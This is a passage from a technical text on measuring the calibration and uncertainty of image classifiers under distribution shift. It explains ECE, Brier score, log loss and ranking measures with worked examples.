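Ordinary training can produce a network that ignores the features that would reveal a shift. Suppose two numbers, u and v, describe each photograph in a cat-or-dog task. The first separates cats from dogs, and the second measures blur and is near zero in all the training photographs. A network that computes its logits from u alone can fit the training set as well as one that uses both, so the training loss does not favor keeping v. The network then gives a blurred photograph the same confidence as a sharp one with the same u. If u predicts the class less reliably in blurred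 photographs, accuracy at that u falls while confidence stays the same.

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) add that discarding information can even improve the fit to the training data when the network relies on accidental patterns in that data.

Even if a network's features preserve the evidence of blur, the last layer may discard it. A ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer. With ten classes, softmax depends on only nine differences between logits, so the features can change in at least 2,039 independent directions without affecting the probabilities. A correction applied to the logits cannot recover evidence that the last layer discarded. Separately trained networks may discard different evidence, which is one reason disagreement within an ensemble can be informative.

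*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network trained to separate two clouds of points in a plane. When tested on a grid of unrelated points, the network mapped the whole plane onto a line and put a point from an empty part of the plane in the same place as one of the classes. A second network, with constraints that roughly preserve distances, kept that point apart from both classes.

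They also offer a proof, but only for deep kernel learning, in which the features feed a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty normally grows with distance from the training points. The training objective includes a penalty that shrinks when the features of different inputs line up, so training pushes the features toward collapse. Standard softmax training has no such penalty, and the proof does not extend to it.

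One set of experiments tested whether models trained on CIFAR-10 were more uncertain on SVHN's house numbers. The score measures how well uncertainty separates the two datasets, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. One deep kernel method scored 0.498 without the distance constraint and 0.959 with it, and another scored 0.876 and 0.958. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 94% without the constraint and 96% with it, so it gave little indication of the difference in separation. The constraint may not explain the whole difference, because the unconstrained models used an older network design, VGG-19, and the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet. House numbers also belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, so these scores do not measure calibration on shifted images.

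*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a check that can rule out collapse but cannot confirm it. The check uses density, which measures how close an image's features lie to those of the training classes. An unfamiliar image with the same features as a familiar one must also have the same density, so if the densities of familiar and unfamiliar images do not overlap, there is no collapse between the two sets. Overlap does not prove collapse, because two different points can lie equally far from the centre of a class.

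*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a related effect, neural collapse, in which trained networks tend to give all training images of a class similar, if not identical, features. This shows that a network discards differences within a class, but it does not show what features the network gives a blurred or rotated image. Feature collapse therefore remains a plausible but unproven explanation for overconfidence on such images in ordinary networks.

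### Networks that do become less confident

Some evidence suggests that confidence does fall on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. For a classifier, this constant is roughly the share of each class in the training set, or about 10% per digit on MNIST. They saw the drift on eight image and text datasets and in several kinds of network, but not on adversarial images, which are altered on purpose to mislead the network.

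In one demonstration, they trained a network on upright digits and showed it 6s rotated by increasing angles. Its average prediction moved towards equal probabilities. This alone does not prove that confidence fell, because the average is also spread out if the network calls one 6 a 4 with 0.98 confidence and another a 5 with 0.98 confidence. Two other results are more convincing. On the eight datasets, they measured the distance from the constant prediction separately for each input, and it shrank as the shift grew. On rotated digits, they found that the signal inside the network became weaker in the later layers.

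One possible explanation for the weaker signal is that each layer responds mainly to certain directions in its input. The features of training images lie mostly along these directions. As images become more rotated or noisy, their features lie increasingly outside these directions, so less of the signal reaches the next layer. Eventually the output depends mainly on the constants built into the layers, which roughly reproduce the share of each class in the training data.

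Kang and colleagues proved part of this for a simplified two-class network, showing that features that fall outside a narrow set of directions lead to a small output. They hypothesize that shifted images produce such features, and their measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 support this. They describe their understanding of the phenomenon as incomplete and cannot predict when it will occur.

The finding of Kang and colleagues is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues because Kang and colleagues looked at the direction of an image, treated as a vector of pixels, while the theorem is about increasing the vector's length in a fixed direction. For example, a rotated digit might produce weak logits such as (0.4, 0.2, 0.1), which give a confidence of 0.39. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the pixels by 20 also multiplies the logits by 20, which raises the confidence to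 0.98.

The drift is harder to explain by feature collapse alone, because the signal would not weaken if all rotated digits had the features of upright digits. Both effects may still occur. Confidence drops when an alteration weakens the features that the last layer uses, but stays the same when it changes only features that the last layer ignores. The measurements of Kang and colleagues are averages, so a minority of rotated digits could still match upright digits in every feature that the last layer uses.

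### The direction of the error

Calibration depends on whether confidence falls by the right amount. For any shift,

change in gap = fall in accuracy − fall in confidence

If accuracy falls from 0.98 to 0.55 and mean confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.75, the network is less confident but still overconfident by 0.20. Kang and colleagues did not report confidence gaps, so we cannot tell from their results which networks lower their confidence enough. Some may lower it too far. At a rotation of 100°, the frozen ResNet-50 of Li and colleagues classified 34.3% of the digits correctly. If it had assigned a probability of 10% to every class, it would have been underconfident by about 0.24.

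The mix argument also does not establish whether a shift will make the classifier overconfident or underconfident. Covariate shift does not have to make harder images more common, and the classifier was underconfident in the clinic with mostly easy patients.

There are two reasons to expect overconfidence more often than underconfidence. First, a network learns most about the images that are common in its training set, and a shift usually gives more weight to images that were rare there, for which r(x) tends to be lower. Second, accurate networks make most of their predictions with high confidence, where accuracy can fall much further than it can rise. At a confidence of 0.956, for example, accuracy can be at most 0.044 higher than confidence but as much as 0.956 lower, so any large calibration error there must be overconfidence.

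The gap under shift also depends on the gap before it. Hekler and colleagues found that several recent networks are underconfident on ordinary images. If such a network starts with a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.88, and a shift lowers both to 0.70, its accuracy falls faster than its confidence, but the gap between them closes. This is one way a model's ECE can go down under shift.

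## Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Researchers summarize most calibration experiments with expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so unlike ECE it also depends on how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The measured values of both can rise when accuracy falls, even if calibration stays perfect, so they are easy to misread in a rotation test.

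### ECE on ten predictions

Suppose a network classifies ten rotated digits, and an experimenter sorts its predictions into two bins, split at a confidence of 0.9:

| Bin | Confidence of correct predictions | Confidence of wrong predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.97, 0.92 | 0.962 | 0.60 | +0.362 |
| Below 0.9 | 0.85, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.55 | 0.710 | 0.40 | +0.310 |
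| All ten | | | 0.836 | 0.50 | +0.336 |

ECE is the average size of the gap over the bins, where each bin counts in proportion to the number of predictions in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, and conf_b and acc_b are the bin's mean confidence and accuracy. Each bin holds half the predictions, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.362 + 0.5 × 0.310 = 0.336.

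The formula estimates the true calibration error, which is the average distance between the network's confidence and its probability of being correct at that confidence, over all the predictions it would make on the population. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) prefer to read the E in ECE as "estimated", because the binned number is not itself an expectation.

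### Signed calibration error

In the example, ECE equals the confidence gap because the network is overconfident in both bins. Leaving out the absolute value gives the signed calibration error:

signed error = Σ (n_b / N) · (conf_b − acc_b) = mean confidence − accuracy

The bin sizes cancel, so the signed error equals the confidence gap and does not depend on the bins. ECE is at least the absolute value of this gap, and it is larger whenever some bins are overconfident and others underconfident.

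With ten bins of width 0.1, for example, the correct prediction at 0.85 gets a bin to itself, with a gap of −0.15. The other occupied bins are all overconfident. The signed error stays at +0.336, but ECE rises to 0.366 because the underconfident bin now adds to the total instead of offsetting part of the overconfidence. Cancellation can also be complete, as in the earlier example of a miscalibrated classifier with a confidence gap of zero but an ECE of 0.1.

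Papers differ in the sign they give the gap between confidence and accuracy. Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, subtract confidence from accuracy, so a negative value means overconfidence. On ordinary ImageNet validation images, they found two convolutional networks, a ResNet-50 and a MobileNetV2, overconfident and two transformers underconfident. ECE alone would not have revealed this difference. Other authors use separate indices for overconfidence and underconfidence. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes these indices and adds that they generally overestimate the true error.

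In a rotation test, errors can also cancel between angles, so the experimenter has to calculate the signed error separately at each one.

### The choice of bins

The same ten predictions give very different ECEs depending on the bins:

| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| One bin | 0.336 |
| Two bins, split at 0.9 | 0.336 |
| Five bins with two predictions each | 0.342 |
| Ten bins of width 0.1, edge values in the lower bin | 0.366 |
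| Ten bins of width 0.1, edge values in the upper bin | 0.416 |
| One bin per prediction | 0.462 |

The two rows with bins of width 0.1 differ only in which bins contain the predictions at exactly 0.60 and 0.80. On a real test set, few predictions fall exactly on a bin edge, so this choice matters much less, but the number and placement of the bins still matter.

Wide bins can hide errors from ECE, because overconfidence in one half of a bin cancels underconfidence in the other. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proves that with unlimited data, the binned error is never larger than the true calibration error. For any set of bins, and any model whose output is a continuous one-to-one function of a single input between 0 and 1, there is a population on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

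The same paper recalibrated a VGG16, an older convolutional network, and measured its calibration error on 25,000 ImageNet images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and higher with finer bins, so the paper concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin value. It measured error as the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, but ordinary ECE showed the same pattern. Sampling noise also grows with the number of bins, so a higher value with finer bins does not always mean that coarser bins hid some of the error.

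No choice of bins solves this problem completely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no estimator, binned or not, can be guaranteed to approach the true squared calibration error without an assumption about the data. The usual assumption is that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, so that predictions at 0.83 and 0.84 are about equally reliable.

### Classes other than the top one

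ECE in its usual form uses only the probability of the predicted class. Suppose two networks both classify a tilted digit as a 4 with 0.6 confidence. One assigns the remaining 0.4 to the 9, and the other spreads it evenly over the nine other digits. If the digit is a 9, the first network gave the correct class a much higher probability, but ECE treats the two predictions identically.

The probabilities of the less likely classes matter when someone acts on them. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* gives the example of a diagnosis system that reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. A doctor needs the 10% to be right too. The paper therefore also defines a marginal calibration error, which checks the probabilities of each class separately and averages the results. This is practical with ten digits, but with the thousand classes of ImageNet, most of the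 probabilities are close to zero and provide little information about calibration.

### Sampling error and falling accuracy

Even a perfectly calibrated network almost always has a positive ECE on a finite test set. Suppose it makes n predictions with confidence p. The share it gets right varies from sample to sample around p, with a standard deviation of sqrt(p(1 − p) / n). ECE counts deviations in both directions as positive errors, so they don't average out. For a roughly normal distribution, the average size of a deviation is sqrt(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The expected gap in a perfectly calibrated bin is therefore

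E|acc − p| ≈ sqrt(2p(1 − p) / (πn))

For n = 100 and p = 0.8, this is about 0.03. It is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many images.

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so the bias grows as accuracy falls towards one half. The next table applies the formula to the accuracies that Li and colleagues measured for their frozen ResNet-50. It assumes an imaginary network that has the same accuracies but is perfectly calibrated at every angle, with a confidence equal to its accuracy in every bin:

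| Rotation | Accuracy | Expected ECE, 100 images per bin | Expected ECE, 1,000 images per bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 30° | 89.2% | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| 60° | 55.0% | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| 100° | 34.3% | 0.038 | 0.012 |

With 100 images per bin, the measured ECE would quadruple between 0° and 60°, although the true calibration error is zero throughout. An experimenter could easily mistake this increase for an effect of rotation on calibration.

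The bias mostly disappears when a bin is badly miscalibrated. If the true gap is 0.20 and the standard deviation of the accuracy is 0.05, the measured gap is sometimes too large or too small but almost never changes sign, so it is right on average. The bias therefore inflates the ECE of well calibrated networks much more than that of badly calibrated ones, which makes the difference between them look smaller than it is.

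Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias by simulation. They fitted smooth curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten real networks, so they could calculate the true calibration error exactly. They then drew many artificial test sets from these curves and compared the estimated errors with the true ones. The usual estimator, with 15 bins of equal width, was clearly biased, most of all for perfectly calibrated models.

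In a separate simulation, detecting a true calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 predictions, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. The simulation used a squared version of the error and confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, so these figures are rough guides for other data. Still, the MNIST test set has 10,000 digits, which suggests that differences of one or two percentage points of ECE on rotated MNIST deserve some suspicion.

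### Equal-mass bins and corrections for bias

The simplest improvement is to replace equal-width bins with equal-mass bins, which contain equal numbers of predictions. This avoids the sparse, noisy lower bins that equal-width binning produces when most confidences are close to 1. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-mass bins consistently gave less biased results. Minderer and colleagues used 100 equal-mass bins to compare ImageNet models.

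Equal-mass bins have another advantage in a rotation test. If confidence falls as the angle increases, predictions move from the top equal-width bin into the sparse ones below, so the noise changes with the angle. Equal-mass bins keep the number of predictions per bin constant, although their edges move and the noise still depends on p(1 − p).

A debiased estimator subtracts the error expected from sampling. For the squared gap in a bin of n predictions, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* gives the formula

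corrected squared gap = (conf − acc)² − acc(1 − acc) / (n − 1)

Suppose 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.84. The squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is about 0.0014, so sampling noise could explain nearly all of the gap. If the accuracy is 0.82, subtracting the correction gives a slightly negative value. Negative values must be kept because they offset bins where chance made the gap too large. With the correction, the number of images required for a given precision grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than in proportion to the number of bins.

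Ordinary ECE uses absolute gaps, which have no equally simple correction. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes an approximate one. It treats the accuracy in each bin as the centre of a normal distribution, calculates how much random variation around that centre would raise ECE, and subtracts that amount.

Roelofs and colleagues proposed another method, which keeps increasing the number of bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. To compare it with the usual estimator, they used each to choose among three recalibration methods for the ten networks. The new method's choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true calibration error for seven networks, compared with three for the usual estimator. The new method performed best on realistic, miscalibrated models, while the debiased estimator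 was better for perfectly calibrated ones.

The bin-increasing method assumes that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues argue for this assumption only where training and test data come from the same source, and rotation can break it. At 180°, the classifier may label upside-down 6s as 9s with some of its highest confidences. Accuracy then falls towards the top of the confidence range, and the method may stop at a few wide bins, in which overconfidence and underconfidence cancel.

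A newer estimator, *V-ECE* (2026), avoids the upward bias by splitting the data. It uses one part of the images to learn a correction to the network's confidence and the other to measure how much the correction helps. For the absolute error, only the direction of the correction matters, meaning whether the network is over- or underconfident at a given confidence. If the learned direction is wrong somewhere, the estimate is too low on average, which is safer than too high when claiming that a shift has made a network miscalibrated.

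### Smooth estimators

ECE can also jump when confidences barely change. Suppose a network classifies ten digit images, each with a confidence of 0.5, and gets five right. Its ECE is zero. If the confidence of the correct predictions rises to 0.501, that of the wrong ones falls to 0.499, and a bin edge lies at 0.5, then one bin has an accuracy of 1 and the other an accuracy of 0, so ECE rises to 0.499.

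By the exact definition, this network is badly miscalibrated, since its predictions at 0.501 confidence are always right. But its confidences differ by only 0.001 from those of a calibrated network. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes measuring the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. That distance is at most the binned ECE plus the average bin width. With 20 equal bins, the width is 0.05, so the bound is too loose to distinguish two networks whose errors are both around 0.02.

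Smooth estimators have no bin edges. They take the difference between correctness and confidence for each prediction and average it with those of neighbouring predictions, giving closer neighbours more weight. In the example, differences of +0.499 and −0.499 lie next to each other and mostly cancel. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes one such estimator, SmoothECE, which weights neighbours with a bell-shaped curve. A fixed rule sets the width of the curve, and the curve is adjusted at 0 and 1, where there are neighbours on only one side.

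Most other smooth estimators leave the width to the user. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) points out that the user then has to choose a width instead of bins, and that a bad width can do as much harm as bad bins. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, one such estimator had the smallest bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the largest for realistic ones.

A SmoothECE plot shows only calibration. It does not show sharpness, the part of a model's score that depends on how informative its probabilities are and not on whether they are calibrated. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) compared two recalibration methods and found them hard to tell apart on SmoothECE plots but easier to distinguish in diagrams that also showed sharpness.

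### A kernel measure and image brightness

ECE weights the error at each confidence level by the share of predictions made at that level, so its value can change under shift even if the accuracy at every level stays the same. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, consider this a drawback when the aim is to rank models. Their example is a model that gives a positive result a probability of 0.3 for one kind of input and 0.6 for another, when the true probability is 0.5 for both, so the errors are 0.2 and 0.1. If 90% of the inputs are of the first kind, the average error is 0.19, and if only 10% are, it is 0.11.

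Their alternative is the conditional kernel calibration error (CKCE). A kernel is a function that scores how similar two objects are, in this case two lists of predicted probabilities. The calculation has three steps:

1. Using the kernel, fit a function that predicts the true label from the network's list of probabilities.
2. Fit a second function in the same way, but with labels distributed exactly as the network's probabilities claim.
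3. Take the squared distance between the two functions.

For a perfectly calibrated network, the functions are the same and the distance is zero. Because CKCE compares functions instead of averaging over images, it depends much less on which predictions are common. In the example with two kinds of input, the simplest version of CKCE is 0.10 for any mix of the two. CKCE also covers all the classes, not just the top one.

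Moskvichev and Sejdinovic tested CKCE on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, whose brightness they varied from −50% to +50% in steps of 10%. CKCE hardly changed for either the vision transformer or the ResNet, and it was lower for the vision transformer at every brightness level. An older kernel measure, which, unlike CKCE, depends on the mix of predictions, was lower for the vision transformer at some levels and for the ResNet at others. They left out ECE because they define it over the whole list of class probabilities, which would require an unmanageable number of bins for a thousand classes.

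They expected a network's true calibration to stay nearly constant as brightness changed, and read the flat curves as a success. But accuracy at a given confidence can change under covariate shift, as the camera example showed, and they did not separately establish that it stayed the same here. A measure that misses a real change would also produce a flat curve. The test shows that CKCE ranks the two networks consistently, but confirming that the ranking is right would require a shift with a known effect on calibration.

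ECE suits a hospital that has changed its scanner and needs to know how wrong the confidences are on the images it now receives, because it gives more weight to errors that occur more often. CKCE is more useful for choosing between two networks before anyone knows what the images will look like.

### The Brier score

A weakness of all calibration measures is that a model can score well on them without using the image. In the tests of Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, a model that always gave each class a probability equal to its overall frequency had the lowest calibration error on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by both CKCE and ECE, even though its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10%.

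The Brier score takes informativeness into account too. For an image with true class y and K possible classes, it is

Brier = Σ (p_k − t_k)²

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and t_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The score for a test set is the average over its images, and lower is better. For the cat photograph with the probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the score is 0.039. If the animal were a dog, it would be 1.50.

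The score runs from 0 to 2, but some papers, including the one by Ovadia and colleagues, divide the sum by the number of classes, K. This lowers the worst possible score to 0.2 for ten digits and 0.002 for the thousand classes of ImageNet, so Brier scores from different papers or datasets are often not comparable.

A simpler version compares only the confidence c with correctness, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

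Brier (top class) = average of (c − correct)²

Of the ten predictions, the correct ones have very small squared errors, except the one at 0.60 confidence, which has an error of 0.16. The squared errors of the wrong ones range from 0.30 at 0.55 confidence to 0.94 at 0.97. The average over all ten, which is the Brier score, is 0.348.

Suppose someone replaces all ten confidences with 0.5 and keeps the predicted digits. Accuracy is still 0.5, so ECE is 0. Every squared error is 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.25, compared with the network's 0.348. The constant confidence is better by both measures, but it doesn't help anyone decide which digits to check.

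The network's confidence averages 0.874 when it is right and 0.798 when it is wrong, so it contains some information about correctness. The network's confidences would therefore score better than the constant on ranking measures such as rAULC, which depend only on the order of the confidences. They do not score better on the Brier score, because the network's overconfidence adds more squared error than this information removes.

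Giving every image a confidence of 0.5 yields an ECE of zero only when the accuracy is also 0.5. On upright digits, where the accuracy is 98.5%, the same confidence would give an ECE of 0.485. Choosing one confidence for all images at each angle would keep the predictions calibrated only if the accuracy at that angle were known in advance.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Suppose a prediction has a probability r of being correct and the network gives it a confidence of c. The expected squared error is

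r(1 − c)² + (1 − r)c² = (c − r)² + r(1 − r)

Only the first term depends on c, and it is zero when c = r. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, so a constant confidence of 0.5 can have an ECE of zero even when more informative, equally calibrated confidences exist.

Averaging over bins leads to a split into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- **Reliability** is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. It is a squared relative of ECE and, despite its name, lower is better.
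- **Resolution** is the average squared difference between the accuracy in each bin and the overall accuracy. It is high if confidence separates predictions that are mostly right from predictions that are mostly wrong.
- **Uncertainty** is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy.

This table applies the split to the two bins of the ten-digit example:

| Confidences | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
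|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin averages, 0.962 and 0.710 | 0.114 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.354 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Bin accuracies, 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.240 |

The first row uses the average confidence of each bin because the split is exact only when all predictions in a bin have the same confidence. Differences in confidence within the bins explain why 0.354 differs slightly from the network's actual score of 0.348. In the last row, the confidences are calibrated and still separate the better bin from the worse one. ECE is zero for both this row and the constant, but the Brier score is lower for this row because its confidences are more informative.

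The split also shows why the Brier score rises under rotation. In the top-class version, the uncertainty term grows from 0.015 at 98.5% accuracy to 0.248 at 55%. A network could be perfectly calibrated at both rotation angles and still have a far higher score at the angle where its accuracy is 55%. Below 50% accuracy the term shrinks again, so the score can improve while the network gets worse at recognizing digits.

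In the version of the Brier score that covers all classes, by contrast, the uncertainty term depends on how common each true class is. Rotation does not change this term, because the test set contains the same digits at every angle. For ten equally common digits, it is always 0.9, or 0.09 after division by K. Lower accuracy therefore reduces the resolution term, and miscalibration raises the reliability term. Ovadia and colleagues plot this version for rotated MNIST, so the rise in their curves combines the two effects.

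This is less of a problem when comparing methods at the same angle. If two networks have nearly the same accuracy, as the methods in that experiment did, a difference in Brier score must come mostly from their probabilities. But when their accuracies differ, the better score may have little to do with calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues report both measures because ECE covers the calibration of the top class, while the Brier score also reflects how well the model classifies.

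### Negative log-likelihood

The other common proper scoring rule is the negative log-likelihood, the −log(p) loss that temperature scaling minimizes, averaged here over the test images. It needs no bins either, and unlike the Brier score it has no upper limit. If a network is wrong with confidence c, the true class has a probability of at most 1 − c, so the loss is at least −log(1 − c):

| Confidence of a wrong prediction | Squared error | Smallest possible log loss |
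|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | 9.21 |

When a network's prediction is wrong, raising its confidence from 0.99 to 0.9999 hardly changes the squared error but doubles the log loss, because the change in log loss depends on the ratio of the probabilities. The probability left for all the other classes is a hundred times smaller at 0.9999, so the network assigns the true class a hundred times less probability.

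On the ten predictions, the average log loss for confidence against correctness is 1.06, compared with 0.69 for a constant confidence of 0.5. If the network had misclassified one digit with confidence 0.9999 instead of 0.97, the average log loss would have risen to 1.63, and the Brier score would have risen from 0.348 to 0.354.

The Brier score and log loss can rank networks differently. Suppose one network classifies nine of ten digits correctly with 0.99 confidence and is wrong about the tenth with 0.9999 confidence. A second network also classifies nine correctly, but with 0.7 confidence in all ten predictions. The first has the better Brier score, 0.10 against 0.13, while the second has the better log loss, 0.44 against 0.93.

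The choice between the Brier score and log loss depends on how much harm confident errors do. If a system acts without a human check above 99.9% confidence, the Brier score is too lenient because it treats 0.99 and 0.9999 as almost equal. But a few mislabelled images, or a few upside-down 6s, can dominate the log loss of a whole test set. Ovadia and colleagues list this sensitivity to very small probabilities as the main drawback of log loss, and note that the Brier score has the opposite drawback because it is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events.

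### Reporting a rotation test

A useful report gives the accuracy, mean confidence, signed error and Brier score at each angle. Accuracy and mean confidence show whether a growing gap comes from accuracy falling quickly or confidence falling slowly. The signed error shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on average, and it is unbiased at any sample size because it is a plain average. The Brier score helps show whether the probabilities are informative. The report should state whether the Brier score covers all classes and whether it is divided by the number of classes, K. If the report includes an ECE, it should also state the type and number of bins.

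Each number needs an interval. For the signed error, the top-class Brier score supplies most of what is necessary, because it is the average square of the same differences:

standard error = sqrt((Brier − signed error²) / (N − 1))

For the ten predictions, the standard error of the gap is sqrt((0.348 − 0.113) / 9) ≈ 0.16. A 95% interval based on Student's t-distribution, which allows for the small sample, runs from about −0.03 to +0.70. Because this interval includes zero, ten digits are too few to establish that the network is overconfident, even with a measured gap of +0.336. With 10,000 digits and the same averages, the interval would extend only about 0.01 on either side of the measured gap.

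The bootstrap can give a 95% confidence interval for each of the other measures. The experimenter draws N images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recalculates the measure, and does this a thousand times or so. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Because a rotation test uses the same digits at every angle, each draw should include a digit together with all its rotated copies. A comparison of two networks on the same images should likewise keep both networks' predictions for each image together. Otherwise the interval for the difference between the two angles or networks will usually be too wide.

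ECE is biased upward, and bootstrapping does not remove this bias. Resampling repeats some images, which adds noise, so the resampled values tend to be even higher than the original. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives intervals for the squared ℓ₂ ECE from a debiased estimator that is approximately normally distributed in large samples.

All these intervals describe one trained network. Another network with the same design and training data but a different random start can have a different gap at 60°. To draw conclusions about a method, experimenters have to train several networks and report how much their results vary.

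## Measures of whether uncertainty ranks errors correctly

Suppose a hospital's physicians have time to reread one scan in five. The hospital needs an uncertainty score that places the classifier's errors in the most uncertain fifth, whatever the score's numerical values. Ranking measures test how well a score does this. They use only the order of the predictions by uncertainty, so they also work for scores that are not probabilities.

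### Distances and densities

ECE subtracts accuracy from confidence, which makes sense only if both are on a scale from 0 to 1. Most deterministic uncertainty methods, which need a single pass through a network with fixed weights, produce other kinds of numbers. Some measure how far an image's features lie from the nearest class centre. Others fit a density to the features of the training images and use its logarithm, which might be −350 for one image and 1,200 for another. These numbers don't correspond to a percentage of correct predictions, so they can't be used directly to compute ECE or the Brier score.

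*ZigZag* (Durasov, Dorndorf and colleagues, 2022) measures uncertainty with a different kind of distance, the one between two outputs of the same network for the same image. The network first processes the image with zeros as an extra input, then with its own first answer in place of the zeros. During training, the extra input is always either zeros or the true label. A wrong first answer therefore creates an image-label combination that did not occur in training, and the second output tends to differ from the first. Durasov and colleagues evaluate this distance with rAULC because they consider the usual calibration measures unsuitable for such methods.

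With enough labelled images, one can still turn a score like this into a probability by fitting a curve that gives the share of correct predictions at each distance, and then calculate ECE. But the result depends on the curve as well as the score, and a curve fitted to upright digits may be wrong for rotated ones. Many of these networks also have an ordinary softmax output, but its ECE does not measure the quality of the distance or density score.

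### AUROC for correct and wrong predictions

Suppose a system accepts all predictions above some confidence threshold and rejects the rest. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of correct predictions the system accepts against the share of wrong predictions it accepts, for every threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the system accepts three of the five correct predictions and two of the five wrong ones among the ten used to illustrate ECE, which gives the point (0.4, 0.6).

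The area under this curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The ten predictions form 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The correct one has higher confidence in 18 pairs, so AUROC is 18/25 = 0.72. A random order scores 0.5 on average and a perfect order scores 1.

AUROC does not depend directly on accuracy. If every wrong prediction occurred twice, accuracy would fall but AUROC would stay the same. This makes AUROC helpful for comparing angles, but it does not show how useful the uncertainty score is when errors are rare. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain tumour classification, therefore adds another measure. It ranks the predictions from most to least uncertain, calculates at each error the share of predictions so far that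 are wrong, and averages these shares. Dividing this average by the overall error rate gives a ratio that is about 1 for a random order. For the ten predictions, the average is 0.74 and the ratio is 1.48. The highest possible ratio is 2 here, but it would be 67 at an accuracy of 98.5%.

Papers also use AUROC to measure how well uncertainty separates familiar from unfamiliar images, as in the comparison of CIFAR-10 with house numbers. This is a different task from separating correct from wrong predictions, so a reported AUROC means little unless the paper states which two groups it compares. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 18 methods on both tasks using ImageNet. They fitted one method to mild corruptions, and it was the best at separating photographs corrupted to that degree from clean ones, but it could not tell correct from wrong predictions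 on the clean photographs.

### Risk-coverage and retention curves

A selective classifier makes a prediction only when its uncertainty is low enough. Coverage is the share of images it classifies, and selective risk is its error rate on those images. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, as *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes. Some papers plot accuracy instead of error, which turns the curve upside down.

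This table adds the ten predictions one at a time, starting with the most confident:

| Predictions kept | Confidence of the last one | Last one correct? | Accuracy of those kept | Accuracy in a perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.98 | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.97 | no | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.95 | yes | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.92 | no | 0.600 | 1.000 |
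| 6 | 0.85 | yes | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 7 | 0.80 | no | 0.571 | 0.714 |
| 8 | 0.75 | no | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| 9 | 0.60 | yes | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0.55 | no | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Mean | | | 0.681 | 0.823 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the mean error rate over all coverages, which here is 1 − 0.681 = 0.319. A perfect ranking would give 0.177 and a random one about 0.5.

The error-retention curve measures the error over all images, including those the classifier rejects. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) replaces the most uncertain predictions with the true labels, as if an expert had answered. Suppose the classifier keeps six of ten predictions, and two of the six are wrong. The selective risk is 2/6 = 0.33, but the error on the retention curve is 2/10 = 0.20.

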